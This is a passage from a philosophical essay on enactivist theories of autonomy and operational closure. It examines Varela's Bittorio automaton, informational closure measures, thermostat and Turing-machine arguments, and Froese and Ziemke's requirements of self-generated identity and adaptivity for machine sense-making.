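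The proposal partly answers the charge of equivocation. The patterns are a little like the components of a cell, because they sustain one another and would disappear without this support. But the proposal requires much more than closure. The program that keeps adding one to a number has no interdependent habits that could break down, and it does nothing to preserve itself.

Barandiaran and Moreno still tie the web to a living body, partly because of how it develops. Early in life, the parts of the nervous system that regulate the internal organs stabilize patterns of activity that benefit the body and disrupt those that harm it. Later, the patterns depend more on one another than on any particular bodily need. Barandiaran and Moreno suggest that even then, emotions that originally regulated the body help restore order when something upsets the web. Behavior must also eventually meet the body's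 metabolic needs, so the nervous system is only locally independent of metabolism.

Their definition of cognition therefore covers "any hierarchically decoupled dynamic domain embedded and embodied in a basic autonomous system". A basic autonomous system is one that materially constructs and maintains itself. The definition allows for life on other planets and for nervous systems not made of neurons, but it excludes a network in a machine that does not maintain itself. In the 2008 paper, they say that robots lack norms of their own because robots have no biological needs, so a robot's goals are really its designer's.

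This claim is stronger than their evidence supports. They give good reasons to think that in animals the body selects the patterns and keeps them stable, but something else might do this in a machine. They seem to leave room for that possibility. The earlier paper says it would be awkward for robotics if only self-constructing things could be cognitive, and the later one recommends trying to build agents that maintain their own organization of behavior, by analogy with metabolism.

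### Thompson's position

In *Mind in life*, Thompson (2007) draws on both readings. He adopts Varela's two conditions for autonomy and, as the philosopher Wheeler quotes him, adds a third, that the processes must determine what interactions the system can have with its environment. In *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) collect passages in which Thompson applies this account to the nervous system. He calls it an autonomous dynamic system that links movement and sensation in a circle. He also counts an ant colony as self-determining, unlike a bank machine, which people control from outside.

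None of these passages requires the autonomous system to be an organism, but the book's main thesis is about organisms. Thompson sums it up in *Précis of Mind in Life* as "Where there is life there is mind", and argues that being alive involves a kind of self-organization that brings with it a cognitive relation to the world.

This makes life sufficient for mind, but not necessary. Thompson says that mind in its most articulated forms belongs to life, which is closer to the organism reading but leaves open whether simpler forms of mind could exist without life. In later work with Di Paolo, he defines an autonomous system as both closed and precarious, which excludes some closed networks without reference to metabolism. His account therefore does not rule out a cognitive artifact in principle, but it gives little support for inferring cognition from closure in existing machines, because he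 classes traditional computational systems, including connectionist networks, as controlled from outside.

### Does closure include too much?

If closure is enough for cognition, many things may be cognitive. Villalobos and Dewhurst illustrate the problem with a thermostat. If its sensor is in one house and its radiator in another, the sensor affects the radiator but not the other way around. If both are in the same house, the radiator also affects the sensor through the air, which closes the loop. They argue that this is the same circularity that Thompson finds in the nervous system, and that a simple computer can have it too. They conclude only that some computers can meet the enactivists' criteria for autonomy. They leave open whether cognition needs something more, but someone who thinks closure is sufficient must count the thermostat as cognitive.

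The list grows because, as Villalobos and Dewhurst note, enactivists also find closure in immune systems, insect colonies, social systems and ecosystems. Varela accepted that the immune system belongs on the list, and called it a cognitive network in the title of his 1988 chapter.

It is reasonable to call the immune system cognitive. It distinguishes one molecule from another and usually responds faster to an infection the body has had before, which looks a lot like recognition and memory. But these abilities support calling it cognitive whether or not it is closed. The immune system is also part of a living body, so a defender of the organism reading can just as easily accept that it is cognitive.

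Social systems are more of a problem for the claim that closure is sufficient for cognition. Varela thought human institutions could be autonomous, but he called only organisms and parts of organisms cognitive. If closure were sufficient, he should have included parliaments. A parliament does notice some problems and ignore others, which a defender could call cognition, but the minds of its members seem to explain that well enough. There is even less reason to attribute cognition to an ecosystem just because its processes depend on one another.

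Someone who takes closure to be sufficient for cognition could accept all these cases. "Cognitive" would then mean little more than "closed", and calling an artificial network cognitive would not imply that it understands anything or that anything matters to it. The alternative is to name something that nervous systems have and thermostats lack. Barandiaran and Moreno's web of mutually supporting habits is a plausible candidate, but to count as cognitive, an artificial network would then have to preserve such a web, not just have circular activity.

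## Which artificial systems are operationally closed?

Varela himself put forward an artificial example, Bittorio, a simulated ring of simple cells that he described in 1988. In 1991 he, Thompson and Rosch used it in *The Embodied Mind* to show how a closed system might find significance in surroundings that contain none beforehand. Other writers have since argued that much more ordinary machines, including a thermostat and a basic computer, are also closed.

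### Bittorio

Varela (1988), in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*, presented the ring to immunologists who were discussing molecules as signs. He complained that the theory of signs had no mechanism by which anything becomes a sign, much as taxonomy once had none for the diversity of species. He meant Bittorio to supply such a mechanism in a form simple enough to follow from start to finish.

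The ring has 80 cells, each active (1) or inactive (0), and all the cells update at once at every step. A cell's next state depends on its two neighbors and on its current state, which selects one of two rules. In one version, one rule makes the cell active if exactly one neighbor is active, and the other makes it active unless both neighbors are. Every cell has the same pair of rules, which Varela writes as an eight-digit number, here 01101110. Varela calls the system closed in the sense that its cells form a ring, with no entrance or exit.

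The rings behave in four ways from a random start, depending on the rules. In some, every cell ends up in the same state. Others settle into a fixed pattern of active and inactive cells, or into a pattern that repeats every few steps. A few show no regularity.

Varela then drops the ring into a random mixture of 0s and 1s, like a living cell in a chemical soup. When one of Bittorio's cells meets a digit, the digit replaces the cell's state, so the encounter changes the cell only if the two differ. In a uniform ring the disturbance soon dies out, and in a chaotic one it has no visible effect. In the other two kinds of ring, a single disturbance can cause a shift from one stable pattern to another.

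With one pair of rules, a perturbation changes Bittorio's pattern and a second perturbation at the same cell changes it back, so only an odd number of perturbations at that cell leaves the ring in a new pattern. Varela calls this ring a recognizer of odd sequences. The ring with rule 01101110 responds only to two perturbations in a row at the same cell.

Varela specified how the cells affect one another and how the surroundings affect a cell. Bittorio's selectivity for odd sequences or pairs followed from these rules, without anyone writing a program to detect them. Varela concludes that Bittorio picks out what is relevant to it from a random world, and that it performs a "minimal interpretation". He says he chose the words "significance", "relevance" and "meaning" deliberately. However, he does not offer Bittorio as a model of how any real cell recognizes anything, and he says that the world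 of relevance becomes apparent to an observer. Still, he thinks that if such a simple system shows a minimal form of signification, living cells, brains and immune systems must show it all the more.

The selectivity is real, but it is weak evidence of meaning. A push-button lamp also distinguishes odd sequences from even ones, because only an odd number of presses changes whether it is on. It does this without a ring of interacting cells, and few people would say that odd numbers of presses are significant to it. Bittorio's patterns are more intricate, but none is better or worse for Bittorio, which keeps updating regardless of which one it is in.

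Bittorio also lacks one of the two loops that Varela found in the nervous system, which makes it an odd model for a theory on which perception depends on action. Activity circulates among its cells, but the ring never acts on its surroundings, so it cannot change what it encounters next. Even if it could move, a random environment would contain no regularities for it to exploit.

Two later papers use an artificial system that does affect its surroundings. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the number of active neighbors, and a glider is a pattern of five active cells that travels diagonally across it. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* treats the glider as if it were autopoietic and separates the perturbations that destroy it from those it survives. The paper uses the glider's reactions to the perturbations it survives to map its cognitive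 domain, Maturana and Varela's term for the interactions a system can undergo without losing its identity. It also traces how a glider and its environment can keep perturbing each other. *Bittorio revisited* (2019) extends this work by finding every life a glider could have on sufficiently small grids.

Unlike Bittorio, then, a glider can cease to exist and alters its surroundings, but it does nothing to avoid a fatal collision. *Bittorio revisited* describes the glider as a toy model. The model is useful because one can spell out terms such as "structural coupling" completely, which is rarely possible. Whether the mapped domain should be called "cognitive" depends on whether one accepts Maturana and Varela's definition.

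### Recurrence and closure

Engineers call a network recurrent if some of its connections form loops, so that its next state depends on its last state as well as on new input. Recurrence is a property of the wiring, unlike operational closure, which is a property of how the whole system works.

A network's wiring can contain loops without its outputs affecting its later inputs, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a recurrent network transcribes speech. Activity cycles through it while a recording plays, but the text it produces does not affect the recording, and the network resets before the next one. The process as a whole therefore runs in one direction, from recording to text. Now suppose a small robot has light sensors that drive its wheels through a network with no loops. Each turn of the wheels changes what the sensors register, so activity circulates through the robot's surroundings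 but not within the network. Maturana would call the robot's circuit closed. A language model that takes its own last word as part of its next input also has a loop, but the loop alone does not settle how to classify the model.

Thompson nonetheless calls connectionist networks, which consist of simple units joined by adjustable connections, heteronomous, or controlled from outside. In a passage that Villalobos and Dewhurst quote, he says that a flow of information from input to output defines the organization of heteronomous systems, and that external mechanisms control them.

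A network that learns under supervision has both marks. A programmer supplies photographs with the correct labels. A training procedure then compares the network's answers with the labels and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. The labels, which come from outside the network, determine what counts as a mistake.

Villalobos and Dewhurst assume that Thompson had supervised networks in mind. In their footnotes they suggest that unsupervised networks might be at least partly autonomous, and that something similar could be true of Bittorio. An unsupervised network learns without labels, for instance by strengthening the connection between any two units that are often active together, so that groupings emerge from the data and the network's own activity.

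Removing the labels answers only part of Thompson's complaint. It removes one kind of outside control, but someone still chose the learning rule, and a network that sorts unlabeled photographs into groups can still take in data at one end and deliver results at the other. An unsupervised network is a better candidate for closure only if its activity also affects its later inputs, and a supervised network could meet that condition too once it is trained.

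Varela's own contrast between closed systems and computers is not much firmer. His paper on Bittorio gives the digital computer as the clearest example of a system defined by inputs and outputs, because the designer assigns the meaning of whatever someone types. But Bittorio is a computer simulation. Varela can reply that Bittorio's ring is closed even if the machine running it is not. Then a computer program can be closed, and one has to say which level of description is relevant.

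### Measuring closure

Whether a system counts as closed seems to depend heavily on how someone describes it, so a numerical measure would be useful. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed one in 2006, called informational closure. According to *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014), a system is closed, roughly, if one can describe it without referring to the environment it is part of.

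Let S be the system's current state, E the current state of its environment and S' the system's next state. The flow of information from environment to system is

I(S';E|S) = H(S'|S) − H(S'|S,E).

Here H is uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the system's next state given its current state, and the second is the uncertainty given the environment's current state as well. The difference is the information the environment adds about the system's next state. If it is zero, the system is informationally closed.

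A one-bit system could copy its environment at each step, where the environment is a series of fair coin tosses. The bit's current value doesn't help predict its next one, so the uncertainty about the next value is 1 bit. Knowing the toss reduces that uncertainty to 0. The flow is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which makes the system as open as a single bit can be.

The next example is an isolated clock, a bit that flips at every step whatever happens around it. Its current value determines its next one, so no uncertainty remains for the environment to remove, and the flow is 0.

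In the third case, the environment alternates between 0 and 1, and the bit flips in step with it. If an observer does not know in advance which phase the pair is in, both values are equally likely. The observer can then predict the bit's next value exactly from the environment's current value, so I(S';E), the information that the environment provides by itself, is 1 bit. The bit's own current value provides the same information, so the environment adds nothing and I(S';E|S) is 0, as it was for the clock. Bertschinger and colleagues call this kind of closure non-trivial because the system carries information about its surroundings while remaining predictable from its own state.

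*A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* (2023) contrasts informational closure with a stricter condition under which no information, new or expected, may cross the boundary. The bit that flips in step would fail this stricter condition if it got its values from the environment. The paper also notes that informational closure holds for a system at particular states and is not a fixed property of the system.

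An informationally closed system is also a complete predictor of itself, as *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) shows. Write S⁻ for the system's previous state. If the next states of system and environment depend only on their current states, then

I(S';E|S) = I(S';S⁻|S) + I(S';E|S⁻,S).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if the flow is zero, the first term is zero too. The system's past then adds no information about its future beyond what its present provides. But the first term can also be zero when the flow is not. The past of the bit that copies coin tosses adds no information either, because the environment alone determines the bit's next value.

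This property is worth measuring, but it differs from Varela's closure. The isolated clock has a perfect score although it contains no network of processes that depend on one another. Bittorio, the ring Varela built to illustrate closure, can fail. When a random digit replaces the state of one cell, the ring's previous state determines every cell except that one. The flow is then 1 bit, so by this measure the ring is as open as the bit that copies coin tosses. In Varela's sense it is closed throughout, because he allows perturbations and asks only how the system's own processes are organized.

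The measure also depends on how the environment behaves. If the copying bit moves from the coin tosses to the alternating environment, its score drops from 1 bit to 0, even though its mechanism has not changed and the environment still causes every change in it. Its record of values is now the same as that of a bit that flips on its own. Telling the two apart would require an intervention, such as holding the environment at 0 to see whether the bit keeps flipping.

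Researchers in this field know about the difficulty. *Autonomy*, a paper that applies a related measure to simple automata, gliders and Varela's early computer model of autopoiesis, says the analysis raises the question of whether to attribute an observed effect to the system or to its environment. It also finds that the division between the two is less neutral than it seems. Bertschinger, in *Autonomy and closure*, stresses that such measures have the advantage of treating closure as a matter of degree, in both natural and artificial systems. They can show how much a system's future depends on new information from outside, but not whether the system produces or maintains anything.

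### The thermostat and the Turing machine

In their paper on enactive autonomy, published online in 2017 and in print in 2018, Villalobos and Dewhurst consider whether a computer could meet three conditions that enactivists apply to the nervous system: closure, self-determination and precariousness.

They begin with their thermostat, whose loop closes only if the sensor and the radiator are in the same house. The parts are the same either way, including the wire from the sensor to the radiator. But within one house, they say, the air works like a second wire, from the radiator back to the sensor. Someone could then equally call the radiator the input device, since it passes signals through the air to the sensor. People choose the usual description because they want to control the temperature of the room, not the state of the wire.

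Some things are still outside the circuit, such as the air in the house next door. If the owner moves the thermostat there, the loop closes through that air instead. The analysis closely follows Maturana's account of the nervous system, with the room in place of the environment that connects an animal's muscles to its senses.

They then apply it to the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation. A head reads one symbol at a time from a tape. That symbol and the current state of a control unit determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the control unit enters next. Villalobos and Dewhurst follow A. J. Wells in treating the tape as part of the machine's surroundings, though most people now think of it as the machine's memory. Wells pointed out that Turing had modeled the machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The head and control unit correspond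 to the person, and the tape corresponds to the paper.

On this interpretation, an ordinary Turing machine resembles the thermostat in one house. What it writes and where it moves depend on what it reads, and these actions in turn affect what it reads later. An open machine would need two tapes. It would read from the first and act only on the second, so nothing it did would affect what it read.

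Closure through the tape is more than a redescription, because it gives the machine more computing power, though not self-production. If a machine can only read one tape and only write on another, it cannot read back what it has written, so its only memory is its finite set of internal states. It could not check whether an arbitrarily long string of nested brackets is balanced. A one-tape machine can do this by crossing out matching pairs as it goes.

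The second condition, self-determination, excludes systems that take instructions from outside. Villalobos and Dewhurst equate it with Maturana's structural determinism, the principle that outside events only trigger changes in a system and never specify them. A Turing machine's sensor, for example, determines which marks are too faint to register. One machine may replace a 0 with a 1 and move up the tape, while another leaves the 0 alone and moves down, so the symbol cannot specify the response.

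They think this holds even for a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other by reading a description of it from the tape. Programmers call such a description a set of instructions, but the same marks would not work as instructions on a machine built differently. In a post on the blog iCog, Dewhurst explicitly compares computing mechanisms with Varela's ring, writing that the structure of a computing mechanism brings meaning to the world it encounters, just as Bittorio does.

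This step is the weakest because structural determinism cannot be what enactivists had in mind when they contrasted an ant colony with a bank machine. Villalobos and Dewhurst acknowledge that Maturana applied it to every physical system.

The remaining condition, precariousness, is that the system's processes would stop or run down without the network they form. Ordinary computers do not meet it, because a power supply keeps them running whether their results are right or wrong. Villalobos and Dewhurst answer that this reflects what users want from computers and is not essential to computing. They imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on some kind of chemical energy and computes where to find more of it, so that its computations and its energy supply would depend on each other.

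They say such a machine would have some degree of precariousness "or something close to that", and that imagining it is not a conclusive demonstration. They leave aside whether it would have its own goals or norms, or be an individual in the enactivist sense. They claim only that some physical Turing machines meet the conditions, and do not defend enactivism or the view that the mind is a computer. They also accept that enactivists may have other reasons to deny that computers are cognitive, such as the importance enactivism gives to subjective experience.

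Dewhurst's blog post goes further, adding that the imagined machine could maintain its own physical structure and would then be precarious in just the same sense as living things. This addition is important because a machine that finds its own fuel can still rely on people for all its parts. The post ends with a film of the small wheeled robots that the British cyberneticist W. Grey Walter built around 1950. They could return to a charging station, which shows that energy-seeking machines are not hard to build, but they did not repair themselves.

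### A second loop inside the program

Estrada (2018), in *Conscious Enactive Computation*, sympathizes with the project but thinks the argument fails as it stands, because the loop between the head and the tape is not enough for a system to construct and maintain itself. In Froese and Ziemke's terms, the machine has behavioral autonomy, like a dishwasher on a timer, but not constitutive autonomy. Estrada adds that the loop exists at only one level. The thermostat and the house regulate the temperature together, but nothing inside the thermostat is organized in the same way, whereas an organism regulates itself at many levels, from its chemistry upward.

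Following work by Matteo Mossio and colleagues, Estrada holds that genuine closure needs at least two levels, and looks for a second one in the machine's control unit. A diagram can show the unit's possible states as circles and the transitions between them as arrows. It contains a closed path if some sequence of arrows leads back to an earlier state. In Estrada's example, water at room temperature follows such a path when it freezes, thaws and returns to room temperature. So does an organism that returns to equilibrium after a disturbance.

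Estrada argues that such paths are more fundamental than organizational closure. Every organizationally closed system follows such paths, but a system can follow one without being organizationally closed. The paths would put computers and organisms on "equal ontological footing". A Turing machine would have one loop between its head and tape and another in its program, which appears to satisfy the demand for two levels. Estrada then partly withdraws the claim, suggesting that it may be more realistic to ask which states a system can reach than how many levels of closure it has.

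The second loop is too easy to find. A program with ten states that runs for ten steps occupies a state eleven times, counting the start, so it must repeat at least one. Every finite program that runs long enough contains a closed path in this sense, whatever it does. A stricter test would require the whole machine, including the tape, to return to an earlier condition. But a Turing machine that does so will repeat the same steps forever and never finish its calculation, which most programmers would consider a fault.

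In the stricter kind of closure, as Gambarotto and Mossio explain it, the structures that channel a system's activity depend on one another for their maintenance. Two loops at different levels are not enough for this kind of closure. A program's return to an earlier state does nothing to maintain the head, the tape or the program. Water that is frozen and thawed also returns to an earlier state, but a freezer and a warm kitchen cause the changes.

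Closed paths may still help with Estrada's question of whether conscious experience involves the world or only the brain. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that patterns of neural firing are enough to explain conscious experience. Estrada grants this but points out that some states, such as being balanced on one's feet, involve the size and weight of the body. The path back to balance then includes more than neurons, even if neural activity accounts for the experience. This is a reasonable way to describe balance, but it assumes a body that can be harmed by falling, and a Turing machine has no counterpart to that.

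### How enactivists reply

Villalobos and Dewhurst report that closure, as Varela defined it in 1979, is a formal property that even an abstract cellular automaton may have, and that later enactivists added precariousness to the definition to exclude such cases. Bittorio, which Varela and his coauthors had presented as autonomous, is a cellular automaton. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) start instead from the living body, which they describe as generating and maintaining itself through constant change.

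The definition of closure also became more demanding. *The Enactive Approach* describes a diagram of processes in which an observer draws an arrow from one process to another only if the first enables the second; merely influencing the second is not enough. In an example from Di Paolo and Thompson that Villalobos and Dewhurst repeat, resetting a thermostat's target changes how it regulates the temperature, but unplugging it stops the regulation.

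This distinction shows a gap in the thermostat argument. If the radiator breaks, the sensor still works and registers a colder room. The radiator influences the sensor's readings, but the sensor can operate without it. Similarly, a Turing machine that loses the ability to write can still read. Both machines have a closed circle of influence, but neither has a closed circle of enabling relations, because the power supply that enables every part lies outside it. The imagined energy-seeking machine comes closer, since its computations and its energy supply would enable each other.

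In *Maintaining coherence in the situated cognition debate* (*Adaptive Behavior*, 2020), Casper and Artese raise nine objections, aimed mainly at *Why post-cognitivism does not (necessarily) entail anti-computationalism* (2017). In that companion paper, Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that enactivists reject computation only because they assume it must involve representations. On recent mechanistic accounts, a computer is a mechanism that transforms states according to rules, and the states need not represent anything.

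Casper and Artese's objection most relevant to closure is that Villalobos and Dewhurst treat enactivism as if it were still the theory of Maturana and the early Varela. In that theory, according to Casper and Artese, autopoiesis and operational closure are enough for a form of autonomy. Enactivists now also require adaptivity, the capacity to detect a drift toward the limits of viability and act against it. Casper and Artese say that neither a Turing machine nor a thermostat is adaptive in any respect. They add that the Turing machine's tape is a deterministic environment, from which no new forms of autonomy could emerge.

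The point about adaptivity is sound for ordinary machines. A thermostat counteracts a falling temperature, but its survival does not depend on the temperature. The energy-seeking machine is harder to dismiss, because running out of fuel would end its activity, and it could search harder as its reserves fell. The objection about determinism is weaker. Putting random symbols on the tape would not make the machine any more autonomous, and nobody supposes that a bacterium would stop being autonomous if its surroundings turned out to follow strict laws.

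Another of the nine objections concerns the body. On the mechanistic account that Villalobos and Dewhurst adopt, the same computation can run in neurons or in silicon. Casper and Artese reply that for enactivists the living body makes a contribution that nothing else could replace. This fairly states what many enactivists believe, but it gives no independent reason to agree with them. Someone who thinks that the nervous system is cognitive because of its organization will deny that the living body is irreplaceable. Casper and Artese call the combination of enactivism and computation "problematic at best" for now, but they do not claim that the two could never fit together.

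Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, question the word "computational" itself. They distinguish between modelling something as a computation and its being one. Their example is the Watt governor, a mechanical regulator for steam engines. An engineer can write an algorithm that describes what the governor does, but the device follows its physical design and calculates nothing. They take the same view of physical computers, whose computations they regard as descriptions people apply to them.

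If they are right, a physical Turing machine may well be closed, but as a mechanism and not because it computes. Someone can describe the thermostat and the room as a circle, but whether the circle explains anything about them is a separate question. In the thermostat, it explains why the temperature stays steady, and in the Turing machine, it explains how a finite device can handle problems of any length. It does not explain why either machine exists or continues to exist, as autonomy does for the cell in Varela's account.

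### Autonomous computers or an easy test?

Villalobos and Dewhurst's conclusion follows if enactivists mean by closure what Thompson's description of the nervous system suggests, a loop in which movement and sensation affect each other. If this loop makes the nervous system autonomous, there is no principled reason to deny that a Turing machine with one tape is autonomous too. Being built by people does not make the machine heteronomous, because closure depends on how a system operates, not on its origin.

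But the same reasoning makes the thermostat autonomous. The better-supported response is to take this as a sign that circular influence was never what made the nervous system special, rather than to accept that autonomy is common and easy to achieve. Machines most easily meet the conditions that exclude the least, and self-determination in Maturana's sense excludes no physical system. Enactivists themselves chose this response when they added precariousness and adaptivity as further conditions.

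Either choice creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the nervous system as a precedent. If circular activity is enough, a great many artificial systems already qualify, including some that nobody regards as cognitive. If the processes must enable one another, most existing machines don't qualify, including robots whose artificial neurons regulate their own activity but draw power from a battery that someone else charges. The nervous system may not qualify either, since its neurons depend on organs outside the neural network for oxygen and glucose.

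## Why do Froese and Ziemke hold that closure without self-maintenance is not enough?

Froese and Ziemke (2009) accept that a system needs a loop between its senses and its actions to have purposes of its own, but deny that the loop is enough. They set out what else a robot would need before anything could matter to it.

### What a sensorimotor loop leaves out

In the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building robots without detailed internal models of their surroundings. Such a model goes out of date whenever something changes, and a program that relies on it has to work out which of its facts matter in the present situation. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Brooks's robots largely avoided it by responding directly to what they sensed. Froese and Ziemke credit this approach with more robust and flexible machines, but they think it left a deeper problem unsolved. A robot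 may steer toward a puddle as reliably as a thirsty animal does, but without the animal's stake in getting there.

The computer scientist Stan Franklin wrote that the one overriding concern of every autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke reply that a thermostat's goal belongs to the people who designed it, so its "concern" is only a figure of speech.

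Froese and Ziemke do not think this can be fixed by programming motives into the robot. Domenico Parisi, for example, described a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke argue that calling one of them "thirst" does not make the robot want to drink. They say the same of modules that score a robot's actions as good or bad. Such a module makes the path from sensors to motors more complicated, but the person who labeled the score still gives it its meaning.

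The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, argued from similar considerations that things are significant to us because of our particular bodies and needs, so a programmer would have to supply a detailed model of a body very much like ours. He saw no chance of this happening. Froese and Ziemke agree that nobody could model even the simplest organism in full. But they think a model should explain a phenomenon and need not duplicate it, so they look for the minimal conditions under which a body gives its owner a perspective.

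### What organisms have that robots lack

Froese and Ziemke draw partly on Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 called a living thing a "natural purpose", meaning that it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree produces its own tissue, and its parts preserve one another. The leaves feed the roots, and the roots supply the leaves with water. In a watch, too, every part is there for the sake of the others, but no part makes another.

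The philosopher Hans Jonas asked what separates an animal from a target-seeking torpedo, since both steer by what they detect. He answered that the torpedo exists whether or not it is running, whereas an organism has to keep going because "to be going is its very existence". Similarly, a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, but a cell whose metabolism has stopped for good is no longer a living cell. Froese and Ziemke call the machine's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing". Jonas thought that having to keep going gives even the simplest organism a concern with continuing to exist.

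Froese and Ziemke say in a footnote that the step from this difference to a meaningful perspective does not follow by logical necessity, and that it leaves open why there is anything it is like to be an organism. They want readers to judge the step by how coherent the resulting theory is. They also start from the assumption that living things have a perspective and the robots of 2009 do not. Self-production is one difference between the two groups, but organisms are also far more complex than those robots and have evolved by natural selection.

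Many biologists and philosophers would say that an animal's goals come from natural selection, so its behavior has a purpose because similar behavior helped its ancestors survive. Froese and Ziemke object that this makes the purpose depend on external history. They also argue that the view refutes itself, because people who act only as selection has shaped them do not act for genuine reasons and so cannot rationally accept the theory. This second objection is weak, because selection may explain why people can weigh reasons without making the reasons any less genuine, just as a teacher's influence may explain why someone can do arithmetic without making the sums wrong.

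### Two requirements

Froese and Ziemke conclude from Kant and Jonas that a system can have goals of its own only if it has constitutive autonomy, meaning that it generates its own identity under conditions that tend to destroy it. Such a system provides a standard for judging events, namely whether they allow it to continue.

The standard is crude, however, because it counts every event that the system survives as equally good. An event that destroys the system has no significance for it, because the system no longer exists. By this standard, a bacterium that is slowly starving is doing as well as one surrounded by sugar.

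Froese and Ziemke therefore add adaptivity, which Ezequiel Di Paolo defined in 2005. For Di Paolo, a system can survive only within a limited range of states, and this range may change over time. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its states and its relation to the environment when it gets close enough to the edge of this range. It distinguishes tendencies that would carry it toward the edge from those that would carry it away, and acts on them accordingly. This weakens tendencies toward the edge or turns them into tendencies away from it, so the system does not reach the edge while still heading outward.

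For example, suppose that x is a bacterium's energy reserve and that the bacterium dies when x reaches 0. An adaptive bacterium with a low reserve behaves differently depending on whether the reserve is falling (dx/dt is negative) or rising (dx/dt is positive). It might swim straight on when the reserve is rising and change direction when it is falling, so the fall slows or reverses before the reserve runs out. Another bacterium might swim on regardless and survive just as long because it started with a large reserve. It would be robust but not adaptive.

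Froese and Ziemke argue that a closed system can monitor its situation without access to the world outside, because it only needs to register how hard its regulatory processes are working to keep it stable. If they have to work harder than before, its situation is getting worse.

Adaptivity makes the system's standard a matter of degree, so conditions can be better or worse as well as survivable or fatal. Froese and Ziemke conclude that sense-making requires both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, a later comparison of organisms with machine-learning systems, sets a stricter requirement for regulation by tying sense-making to a hierarchy of processes that monitor and adjust viability on several scales.

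Some philosophers have used the candle flame against enactivism, and requiring adaptivity rules it out. But Froese and Ziemke also hold that constitutive autonomy alone brings a basic kind of goal, and a flame comes close to "being by doing" because it exists only while it burns. They would have to either accept that the flame has a goal or deny that it is constitutively autonomous, perhaps because it is not a distinct enough unity.

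### Two design principles

Froese and Ziemke turn the requirements into advice for engineers. An artificial system must be able to generate its own identity, at least at the right level of description, and must actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings to stay within limits of viability.

Froese and Ziemke call self-generated identity the hard problem of enactive AI, because a designer cannot simply install it. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had drawn a similar contrast between a watch, which a watchmaker assembles from finished parts, and a newt, which grows its parts from a single cell. An engineer would have to create conditions in which an agent forms by itself and then behaves in the desired way. They think artificial evolution, in which a program breeds and selects successive versions of a robot, cannot do this, because it needs individuals to select among and a programmer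 has to specify what counts as an individual.

Froese and Ziemke expect a practical benefit if anyone manages to build an autopoietic system. An ordinary regulator, such as a thermostat, protects the quantity it controls but not itself. An autopoietic system keeps its own organization constant, so it also protects the parts that do the regulating.

The principle about regulation is easier to satisfy because Froese and Ziemke deliberately leave open where the limits of viability come from. An experimenter can therefore choose the limits to study regulation separately. On their account, a robot whose limits are chosen this way may be a useful model, but it does not make sense of anything for itself.

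### The robot on the table

Froese and Ziemke base their case for requiring self-generated identity on an exchange with Paul Bourgine and John Stewart. They report that Bourgine and Stewart, in a 2004 paper, called a system cognitive if and only if its sensations trigger actions in a specific way that satisfies a viability constraint. Bourgine and Stewart left that term vague so that the definition could also cover nonliving things by "metaphorical extension".

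They imagined a robot on a table with two constraints: it must keep moving, and it must not fall off the edge. If it uses its sensors to satisfy them, it is cognitive by their definition. The robot does not produce itself, so they concluded that a system can be cognitive without being autopoietic.

To show that the reverse is also possible, they described a mathematical model of a very simple cell. Its membrane is a sphere made up of molecules of type C, and it works as follows:

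1. Molecules of type A, the raw material, pass freely through the membrane from outside.
2. At the membrane's inner surface, two A molecules combine into one B, with the C molecules as catalyst (A + A → B).
3. The B molecules cannot cross an intact membrane, so they build up inside, to a certain limit.
4. Each C molecule eventually decays into a D (C → D), which drifts away and leaves a hole.
5. A B molecule that meets the edge of a hole turns into a C and repairs it (B → C).

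*The embodied transcendental* explains that the cell lasts as long as the holes in its membrane stay few and small enough, but collapses beyond a threshold. Bourgine and Stewart considered the cell autopoietic because its reactions produce the membrane and the membrane makes the reactions possible. But they saw nothing in it that could sensibly be called a sensation or an action. A B molecule repairs a hole because it happens to bump into the edge, and no part of the cell registers the number of holes.

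Froese and Ziemke object to the robot but not to the cell, which illustrates their own point that self-production without adaptivity isn't enough for sense-making. They say an experimenter could add any further constraint, such as a rule that the robot must keep to one half of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would then be cognitive for as long as it happened to stay in that half and would stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, even though crossing matters only to the experimenter.

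As stated, the example is not quite fair to the definition, which requires the robot's sensations to trigger the actions that satisfy the constraint. A robot that stays in one half by luck would never have counted as cognitive under the new rule. But the objection is easy to repair by sticking a strip of tape across the middle and programming the robot to turn around when it senses the tape. The robot would then fully meet the definition, but the tape would still matter only to the experimenter.

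A fall from the edge might smash the robot, and a defender of Bourgine and Stewart could point out that this makes the edge different from the tape. But an intact robot does nothing to keep itself in existence, and people could just as easily have programmed it to drive off the table. The example therefore supports the conclusion that the robot's norms are not its own. It does not settle whether the robot is cognitive, which depends on whether cognition requires norms of one's own. Bourgine and Stewart's definition does not require them, so the dispute is partly about how to use the word "cognition".

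Froese and Ziemke also object to Bourgine and Stewart's definition of action, which covers any interaction that affects the nearby environment or changes the system's relation to it. By this definition, the robot acts even when someone tilts the table and it rolls a few inches, because its relation to the table has changed as much as if it had driven there. Froese and Ziemke follow Di Paolo, who distinguishes interactions that a system merely undergoes from those it regulates, and counts only the regulated ones as behavior. They add that regulation needs a center to which it belongs, and that a system acquires such a center by producing its own identity.

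The distinction is useful, but it does not show that the center of activity must also produce itself. Driving differs from rolling because the robot's controller adjusts its motors in response to its sensors, and we can recognize that difference in a machine that people built. Froese and Ziemke still need Jonas's argument to establish the requirement of self-production.

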